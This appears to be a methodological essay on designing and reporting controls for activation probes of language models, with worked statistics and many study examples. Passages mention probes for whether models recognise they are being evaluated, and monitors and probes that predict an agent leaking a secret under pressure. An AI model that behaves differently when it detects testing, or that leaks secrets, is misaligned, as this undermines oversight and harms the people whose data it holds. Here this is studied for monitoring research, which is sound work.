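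interaction = [s(W₁, q₁) − s(W₁, q₂)] − [s(W₂, q₁) − s(W₂, q₂)]

If s is the sum of one contribution from the clip and one from the question, both brackets equal the difference between the questions' contributions, and the interaction is zero. The measured interaction averaged 0.429, with an interval of 0.378 to 0.482, so the probe's output depends on whether the clip matches the question.

The shuffled-label control that scored 0.578 is informative because its score differs from 0.5. The researchers shuffled labels within groups, which preserves each group's share of "ready" clips. They attribute the 0.578 to sources having different shares, since the activations can reveal a clip's source. They therefore compare the probe's 0.827 on these videos with about 0.58 rather than 0.5.

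That comparison still overstates the probe's lead. The clips in this test all start at the beginning of the video and get longer, so more evidence arrives as time passes, and elapsed time alone scored 0.722. The probe's lead over the best of these alternatives is about 0.10 rather than 0.25. Elapsed time doesn't fully explain the probe's score, which still had a correlation of 0.378 with the share of the evidence shown after adjusting for progress through the video.

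### How close to 0.5 is close enough

With 100 examples in each class, the AUROC of a classifier that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.04. A baseline that scores 0.54 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.62, so a baseline "near chance" could still be a useful classifier. If the baseline's true AUROC is 0.55, a one-sided test at the 5% level will detect the difference from chance only about a third of the time.

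Uncertainty in the baseline matters more when the probe's score is close to it. A baseline of 0.54 with an interval that includes 0.60 is precise enough to show that the cue it detects can't account for a probe score of 0.85, although a weak cue may exist. The same baseline shows very little if the probe scores 0.60.

A claim that the prompt contains no usable signal needs more data. The researcher should choose an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest departure from 0.5 that would be too small to matter. With a margin of 0.05, the whole 90% interval has to fall between 0.45 and 0.55. (An interval of 90% corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

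| Examples in each class | 90% interval around a score of exactly 0.500 | Chance of meeting the margin if the true AUROC is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.433–0.567 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.453–0.547 | 7% |
| 570 | 0.472–0.528 | 80% |

These figures assume independent examples. When several responses share a prompt, the researcher should compute the interval by resampling whole prompts, which usually makes it wider.

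### Scores below chance

A control far below 0.5 is not at chance. In another experiment in the video study, the researchers asked about one object that appeared in the frames and one that didn't, so identical frames occurred once in each class. Raw visual features should have scored exactly 0.500 but scored 0.069. The split kept all questions about one object together, so the two copies of the frames could end up in different folds, the same problem that Yen had with paired examples. Keeping both copies in one fold brought the score back to 0.500.

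A probe can also score below chance because its direction points the wrong way on new data. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a difference between test prompts and ordinary use in six open-weight models. They built a direction from the last-token activations of 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair described a real user and the other an evaluator. They then applied it, without refitting, to 100 questions from an honesty benchmark and 100 requests from real users, and repeated this with ten test samples.

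At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5. Reversing the direction's sign would turn an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, so a score that low wouldn't mean that the activations lack the difference. But it wouldn't support using the direction to detect tests either, because a direction whose meaning changes between datasets is unreliable.

The monitoring model's 0.40 in Raghav's study has a different cause. When the outputs weren't grouped by scenario and round, the monitor scored 0.86. It gave high scores when the second agent was applying pressure, and pressure predicts leaks. But among outputs under the same pressure, it tended to rank the leaking ones lower than the rest. Reversing its scores would give 0.60, far below the trained text classifier's 0.86.

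Researchers should therefore look at how far a control's AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction. Before running their models, the video researchers checked whether incidental properties of their clips predicted the labels, and they treated an AUROC of 0.428 as seriously as one of 0.572. A researcher who wants to reverse a control's scores should choose the sign using the training data, not the test set.

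### When the probe may have failed

A last-prompt-token probe may score near chance because the activation doesn't contain the information, or because the probe can't extract it. Anyone who claims that a signal arises during the reasoning has to rule out the second explanation.

Heidari and colleagues encountered this problem with Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model. At the last token, their direction had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and stayed near chance in the rest. But when they averaged the probe's scores over all the tokens in each prompt, the scores also separated tests from ordinary use in the middle layers. The difference was still present at other tokens, so the last-token results alone didn't show that Nemotron had discarded it early on.

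This doesn't establish that Nemotron recognises tests. The benchmark questions and user requests also differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge, and averaging over every token exposes the probe to more of those differences. The null result at the last token may also occur because a direction built from 16 pairs doesn't transfer to these prompts. Fitting a new probe at the last token, on other benchmark questions and user requests, would help distinguish a failure to transfer from missing information.

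*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) uses positive controls to address this ambiguity. Sion gave Gemma-4-31B the rules of a branching path and had it choose between two first steps, to test whether the activation at the last prompt token also contains information about the path the model rejects. For two versions of each puzzle, the probe had to pick a state on the rejected path from six labels. It was right in both versions for 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 2.8% for independent guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used simple text features and the model's choice.

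Later tests showed that the original probe couldn't reliably identify even labels that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen path, although simple linear probes could read the model's choice from the activations with at least 97% accuracy. The original probe represented each label by a vector that ignored its context, and using the label's activation in the prompt worked much better. Sion therefore describes the first result as a measurement failure, not evidence that the model lacks the information.

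The redesigned puzzles had two possible continuations of the rejected path. Swapping two labels in the rules changed which continuation led to a reward but didn't change the model's choice. The probe picked the right continuation 47.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. As a positive control, the probe also had to identify the first state on the chosen path from twelve candidates with at least 80% accuracy. It reached only 39.9%, so Sion called the null result inconclusive.

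After Sion added training data and used the positive control to choose the layer, accuracy on that control rose to 88.6%. Accuracy on the rejected path was still only 52.1%, with an interval of 48.0% to 55.7%.

Passing the positive control matters because a near-chance score is weak evidence of absence if the probe often misses information that is present. Suppose the information is equally likely to be present or absent, and the probe scores near chance 95% of the time when the information is absent. If the probe also scores near chance 90% of the time when the information is present, a near-chance score raises the probability of absence from 50% to only 51%. If it does so just 10% of the time, the same score raises that probability to 90%.

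Sion's positive control doesn't show that the miss rate was as low as 10%. The first state on the chosen path is closely tied to the model's answer, so it is probably easier to detect than anything on the rejected path. A closer comparison is the continuation of the chosen path, with the candidate labels' activations held identical between versions. The probe got 71.2% of those right, but Sion ran this check after the main analysis, on only 26 puzzle families.

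Small effects also remain possible. Sion estimated that a new test with about 600 families would have a 35% chance of detecting an advantage of two percentage points. The null result also depends on the order of the prompt. When the changed rules came before the candidate labels, the probe identified the continuation of the rejected path 70.3% of the time.

Sion also had to correct the level of chance. It had originally counted a pair as a success if the probe was right in both versions, and assumed that guessing would succeed 25% of the time. That assumption was wrong because the correct answer switches between the versions. A probe with no information that always switches its answer is right in both or wrong in both, so it succeeds half the time, while one that never switches is right in exactly one version and never succeeds. Both get 50% of the individual versions right on average, so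 Sion changed to scoring each version separately.

A good positive control uses the same token, a similar number of examples and a signal about as weak as the one the researcher wants to exclude. Predicting the subject of a question with an AUROC of 0.99 would show that the code works, but not that the probe could detect a faint sign of an error. Planting an artificial signal and weakening it, as Han and colleagues did, gives a better idea of what the probe would miss. A model known to have the signal can also be a positive control. In *Why2Speak*, the version trained to decide without reasoning served as one, because the probe could predict its decisions at the prompt.

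### A placebo from before the request

Raghav also used an earlier part of the conversation as a placebo. In the gpt-oss-20b experiments, the second agent waited before asking for the secret, so the first agent produced some outputs after reading the secret but before being asked for it. Raghav applied the probe to those outputs and scored how well it predicted whether the episode would end in a leak. The AUROC was 0.46, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.51.

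The probe's 0.91 is for predicting whether the very next output will leak, so comparing it with this 0.46 would be misleading. A probe on the outputs after the request scored only 0.61 at predicting whether the episode would ever leak, and that is the fairer comparison.

The placebo is evidence against the idea that leaking episodes were different from the start, perhaps because of something the agent wrote early on. A probe that relied on such a lasting difference should also have scored above chance before the request. But the placebo can't distinguish a decision by the agent from a cue in the request, because neither existed at that point.

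Other controls suggest that most of the signal comes from the incoming text. The classifier trained on word counts scored 0.86, and a separate probe restricted to the newest messages and tool results scored 0.93. Checking only whether the agent had just read the file with the secret scored 0.80.

### Which results each claim needs

The same control score can support one claim and undermine another, so the table gives the results that each of three common claims needs.

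| Claim | Shuffled labels | Probe at the last prompt token | Prompt-only classifier | Further control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model computed the signal during its reasoning | Near chance, allowing for selection | Near chance, while a positive control at that token succeeds | Near chance | A classifier that reads the reasoning, and within-prompt AUROC |
| The model knew its answer, or whether it would succeed, before answering | Near chance, allowing for selection | High | Clearly below the probe | A shuffle within levels of difficulty if the label is correctness, and steering |
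| The activations reveal more than the text shows | Near chance, allowing for selection | Clearly above the prompt-only classifier, if the claim concerns the prompt | Below the probe, but not necessarily at chance | The best of several trained classifiers that read the same text as the probe |

The first row applies to the claim that the whole signal arose during the reasoning. The weaker claim that the reasoning added to an existing signal can be true even if the probe at the last prompt token and the prompt-only classifier both score well above chance. Evidence for it would have to come from the rise in the probe's score during the reasoning.

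The claim that activations reveal more than the text depends more on how far the probe outperforms a text classifier than on whether that classifier is at chance. In Raghav's development data for gpt-oss-20b, the probe led the better of two word-count classifiers by 0.043, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.080. On new Qwen3-32B episodes, the lead was 0.02, and its interval included zero. Both probes scored above 0.9, but their small leads are only weak evidence that the activations add anything to the text.

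## Reporting the controls beside the probe's score

Suppose a paper gives a probe's AUROC as 0.85 and adds that "shuffled labels gave chance performance". A reader can't tell whether the researcher shuffled labels by response or by whole prompt, chose the layer again after shuffling, or ran one shuffle or a thousand. Each of these details affects what the control could have detected, so any report of the control has to include them.

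### Details that change the score

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined a common way to measure whether models recognise that they are being tested. Researchers subtract the average activation on prompts that resemble ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test, then score how well this direction separates new examples. Published descriptions of the method often omit which layers are included, which tokens are averaged, whether long prompts are cut, and which newline convention the prompt file uses. Noël ran 12 versions that all fitted the published description. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, more than any other single source and over ten times as much as the choice of model.

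The wording of the prompts also mattered. When Noël changed only the text that made a prompt look like ordinary use, the correlation between the score and model size across four Qwen2.5 models went from +0.94 to −0.82. Without the exact prompts, a reader can't tell whether such a trend comes from the models or the wording.

For the invented example with 200 prompts, a sufficient description would look like this:

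| Detail | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Label | Positive if the final answer is wrong |
| Metric | AUROC |
| Class balance in the test set | 120 wrong and 280 right responses |
| Split | By prompt, with 160 for training and 40 for testing |
| Responses | Ten per prompt, sampled at temperature 1 |
| Token positions | The newline that ends the chat template, and the last token before the answer line |
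| Layer and penalty | Chosen by cross-validation on the training prompts, separately at each position |
| Prompts and template | Printed in full in an appendix |

The class balance is useful to report even with AUROC, because the numbers of positives and negatives determine how far an uninformative probe's score is likely to be from 0.5 by chance.

Every control should use the same metric, test prompts and selection procedure as the probe, so that none of the probe's lead comes from a more thorough search.

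### A results table for the invented example

All the numbers in this table are made up. Each text classifier is the best of three, chosen on the training prompts. The plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations over the shuffles.

| Test | AUROC | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-reasoning probe, all pairs of responses | 0.85 | Exchanging whole prompts' labels: 0.50 ± 0.04 over 999 shuffles, p = 0.001 (the lowest possible) |
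| End-of-reasoning probe, pairs from the same prompt | 0.77 | Shuffling labels within each prompt: 0.50 ± 0.04 over 999 shuffles, p = 0.001 (the lowest possible) |
| Last-prompt-token probe | 0.73 | End-of-reasoning probe leads by 0.12 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.17) |
| Text classifier, prompt only | 0.70 | End-of-reasoning probe leads by 0.15 (0.09 to 0.21) |
| Text classifier, prompt and reasoning | 0.81 | End-of-reasoning probe leads by 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |

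Each shuffle repeated the choice of layer and penalty. Each p-value needs the lowest possible value reported beside it. With 999 shuffles that value is 0.001, and a reader who doesn't know this may mistake a limit set by the number of shuffles for a measure of how strong the evidence is.

The table supports this sentence: "On new prompts of this kind, a linear probe at the end of the reasoning predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85, 0.12 higher than that of a probe at the last prompt token, and ranked responses to the same prompt better than chance."

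The probe's lead over the classifier that read the reasoning has an interval from −0.01 to 0.09. This range includes both no lead and a fairly large one, so the researcher can't claim that the activations reveal errors that the written reasoning does not, or that the activations add nothing.

It also doesn't support the claim "The model recognises its mistakes as it reasons." The researcher never changed the activations, so there is no evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads. The text classifier's score of 0.81 also suggests that much of the signal is in the words, perhaps because the model hedges more, or writes less, when it is making a mistake.

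### Intervals for the probe's lead

To get the intervals in the table, the researcher would do the following:

1. Draw 40 prompts at random from the 40 test prompts, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all ten responses to each prompt drawn.
3. Score the probe and the baseline on this sample and subtract.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

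Scoring both classifiers on the same sample makes the interval narrower when their scores rise and fall together. If their standard errors are a and b and the correlation between their scores is ρ, the standard error of the lead is

√(a² + b² − 2ρab)

With a = b = 0.025 and ρ = 0.5, the standard error of the lead is 0.025, so a lead of 0.04 has the interval of −0.01 to 0.09. A reader with only the two separate standard errors would have to assume ρ = 0 and would get −0.03 to 0.11.

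Drawing prompts rather than individual responses usually makes the interval wider, because responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other. For an average over groups of m examples, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

where r is the correlation between examples in the same group. AUROC is not a simple average, but the formula gives a rough idea. With ten responses per prompt and r = 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so resampling individual responses would make the interval about 1.7 times too narrow. The lead of 0.04 would then have an interval of about 0.01 to 0.07, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the activations add something to the text. If many prompts come from one template or document, the researcher should draw whole templates or documents instead.

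These intervals describe the fitted probe and baseline on new prompts. They leave out the variation from retraining both on different data. Running the analysis on several random splits gives some idea of the size of that variation, although the splits share examples and so aren't independent.

### Six shuffles in one table

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) gives a good example of how to report shuffles. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Zare took five neural networks that other groups had pretrained on large EEG datasets and fitted probes to their outputs to detect seizures and diagnose dementia. One table lists all six completed shuffle tests of diagnostic labels, each with 100 shuffles. Four of them appear here, including two on telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia.

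| Network and task | Real AUROC | Shuffled mean ± SD | p | What Zare shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVE, seizure or no seizure | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 0.0099 | Labels of four-second windows within each patient |
| REVE, Alzheimer's, frontotemporal dementia or healthy | 0.805 | 0.490 ± 0.068 | 0.0099 | Diagnoses among participants |
| BIOT, Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 0.687 | 0.498 ± 0.090 | 0.0198 | Diagnoses among participants |
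| REVE, Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 0.670 | 0.517 ± 0.106 | 0.0990 | Diagnoses among participants |

The last result was not significant at the 5% level, and Zare reports it alongside the others. Its p-value of 0.0990 with 100 shuffles means that nine shuffled runs scored 0.670 or higher. With only 59 participants, shuffled scores often differed from their mean by 0.1 or more, so a score of 0.670 was not unusual.

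Zare also records which version of the analysis each test used. REVE's main score on this task was 0.767, from an analysis that classified each four-second window separately. The shuffle test instead averaged each participant's windows into one vector, which gave 0.670. The missed result therefore doesn't test the 0.767 score, and Zare didn't run a shuffle on the analysis that produced it.

The seizure test has the narrowest spread, probably in part because Zare shuffled the windows one at a time. A seizure usually covers several consecutive windows that look alike, so shuffling whole stretches of recording would give a wider spread. But the real score is 29 standard deviations above the shuffled mean, so even a spread several times as wide would probably not change the conclusion.

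REVE passed the shuffled-label control (p = 0.0099), but that result didn't show whether the pretrained network was better than simpler methods. On the seizure task, REVE scored 5.4 points higher than the strongest classifier built from hand-designed features, with an interval of −0.4 to 11.2 from resampling patients. Without that interval, a reader could easily mistake the p-value for evidence that REVE was better than the classifier.

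### Saying what each control is for

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), Yu, Kong and colleagues studied how language models judge responsibility and blame. They gave models short stories in which someone comes to harm, and fitted probes for five properties of a character's involvement, such as whether the character acted intentionally or could have foreseen the outcome. The probes used the activation just before the model wrote its judgement. Three controls used the same splits, classifier type and metric (balanced accuracy) as the probes.

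In the first control, the researchers shuffled the training labels to test whether the probe's accuracy depends on the match between labels and activations. In the second, they compressed each activation to 64 random combinations of its entries. They point out that this isn't a chance baseline, because the compressed version still contains some of the original information. In the third, they used a text classifier based on short character sequences from the story to measure how much the wording reveals without the model.

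The three controls serve different purposes, so they need not all score 50%. The shuffled probes stayed near chance. The full probes generally beat the compressed ones, which suggests that compression to 64 numbers loses some of the information. Yu and colleagues claim a lead over the text classifier across most layers only for the three larger models, so surface wording remains a plausible explanation for the probes' scores in the two smallest.

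The researchers also state that the text classifier didn't receive the model's written reasoning. The probe came after that reasoning, where the model may already have written that a character acted on purpose. So the probe's lead over the text classifier can't show that the activations contain anything beyond that text. Readers can recognize this limit because the researchers described the classifier's input.

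Their statistics are less consistent. They computed intervals for the accuracy of the models' judgements by resampling whole groups of scenarios. But they tested the effects of steering the models along the probes' directions as if every question were independent, even though several questions can concern the same story. They acknowledge that those p-values ignore this dependence.

### A standard that its own study doesn't fully meet

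Even a paired interval can mislead if the researcher selects the classifiers by the wrong criterion. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on image classifiers. Some of these models produce routing signals, which describe how information moves through their layers. Researchers have found that a probe predicts whether a model is right more accurately when it is given these signals along with the model's confidence, and have inferred that the signals contain information about errors that the confidence doesn't.

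Liang and colleagues replaced the real labels with artificial ones that depended only on the model's confidence, so routing could not add information. They then compared a neural network probe that received confidence and routing with one that received confidence and zeros in place of routing. In 308 of 600 comparisons, the intervals showed a gain from routing on both measures of prediction error, while linear probes showed none.

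The cause was the software's early-stopping option, which the researchers had switched on. It scored each probe after every pass through the training data and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, but the researchers compared the probes on the quality of their predicted probabilities. In a test where every probe trained for 100 passes, this rule chose the version of the confidence-only probe from pass 18 on average, while selecting by log loss, one of the reported measures, chose the version from pass 56. The routing probe had therefore beaten an undertrained baseline. Changing the rule reduced the false gains in that test from 50 of 120 comparisons to none.

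But the corrected comparison also missed real signals. The researchers planted a weak signal in two settings and made 20 attempts to detect it in each. The corrected comparison never found it, while a different permutation test found it 11 times in the first setting and 10 in the second.

They recommend that anyone making such a claim report four things:

- how they fitted and selected both probes, including the rule for when to stop training
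- what the shuffled or random comparison assumes
- what information each input contains and leaves out
- how often the complete decision rule raises false alarms and how often it misses a real signal

They then compare their own study with this list in a table. Their original neural network probes broke the first rule because they selected by accuracy, and they explain in the table how a later analysis corrected this. On the last item, they measured error rates for single tests, but their final rule required a positive result in at least two training runs, and they never established how often that rule would detect a real signal. The self-assessment is useful mainly for this second entry, because a reader who saw only the measured rates might assume that they applied to the final conclusions.

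The lesson about stopping rules applies mainly to correctness probes that are neural networks, because logistic regression usually has no such rule. The study measured prediction error rather than AUROC, so the size of the effect on AUROC is unknown.

### Subtracting a control or printing both scores

Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is the probe's score minus the control's. The practical argument for making it the headline number is that nobody can then quote a high accuracy and forget that the probe did nearly as well on random labels.

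Reporting only the difference between the probe's score and the control's discards too much, though. A probe that leads its control by 0.12 puts about a quarter fewer pairs in the wrong order if the scores are 0.62 and 0.50, but four fifths fewer if they are 0.97 and 0.85. The difference also doesn't show how much the control varies. In Zare's table, the real score exceeds the shuffled mean by 0.291 on the seizure task and by 0.315 on the three-way diagnosis, but the first gap is 29 standard deviations of the shuffled scores and the second is fewer than five.

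Noël addresses the second problem by dividing the difference by the control's own spread. Noël's random-label and random-direction controls differed more in their spread than in their average. Dividing by the spread makes it easier to see whether a score exceeds chance, but the resulting standardised score is a poor measure of how good a probe is, because the spread shrinks as the test set grows. With four times as many independent examples, the standardised score would roughly double even if the probe were no better.

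Reporting both scores avoids these problems and still lets a reader subtract. For a baseline, the researcher should also report the paired difference and its interval, since a reader can't work out the interval from the two scores. For a plain shuffle, subtracting the control's score is almost pointless because it mostly removes 0.5.

### Choosing controls before seeing the results

A researcher who picks the controls after seeing the probe's score can stop at the first baseline that the probe beats. Fixing the controls in advance prevents this. It also makes the claim easier to falsify, because the researcher has to write down what control score would count against it. Barez and colleagues note in their review that there have been recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible.

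A strict plan can miss the most damaging explanation, which may only become apparent later. On Zare's seizure task, REVE led the simple hand-designed features by 9.3 points, with a nominal p-value of 0.012. Zare then added a stronger classifier after seeing the results, and the lead shrank to 5.4 points, which was inconclusive. Liang and colleagues had fixed their main screening rule before analysing the confirmatory runs, but their plan included the faulty stopping rule, so refusing to go beyond the plan would have kept the mistake.

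Whether a late control deserves suspicion depends partly on which result it favors. Zare's stronger baseline worked against the network that had been ahead, so Zare can't have chosen it to make that network look good. A late comparison would deserve little weight if a probe had lost to the planned baseline and its author then found a weaker one it could beat.

The more controls a researcher runs, the more likely it is that at least one will differ significantly from chance by luck. If ten independent controls should all score 0.5 and the researcher tests each at the 5% level, the probability that at least one looks significant is about 40%. Reporting only the worst control exaggerates the problem, though leaving it out would hide the problem.

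The best compromise is to fix the metric, the split and a few main controls in advance, then report every control that was run, along with any abandoned ideas, and mark the controls added later. Noël mentions testing and then withdrawing a rule that excluded the first and last layers from the main analysis. Zare says that the four conditions used to judge the networks came after the analyses, so readers know not to treat them as a pass-or-fail test fixed beforehand.
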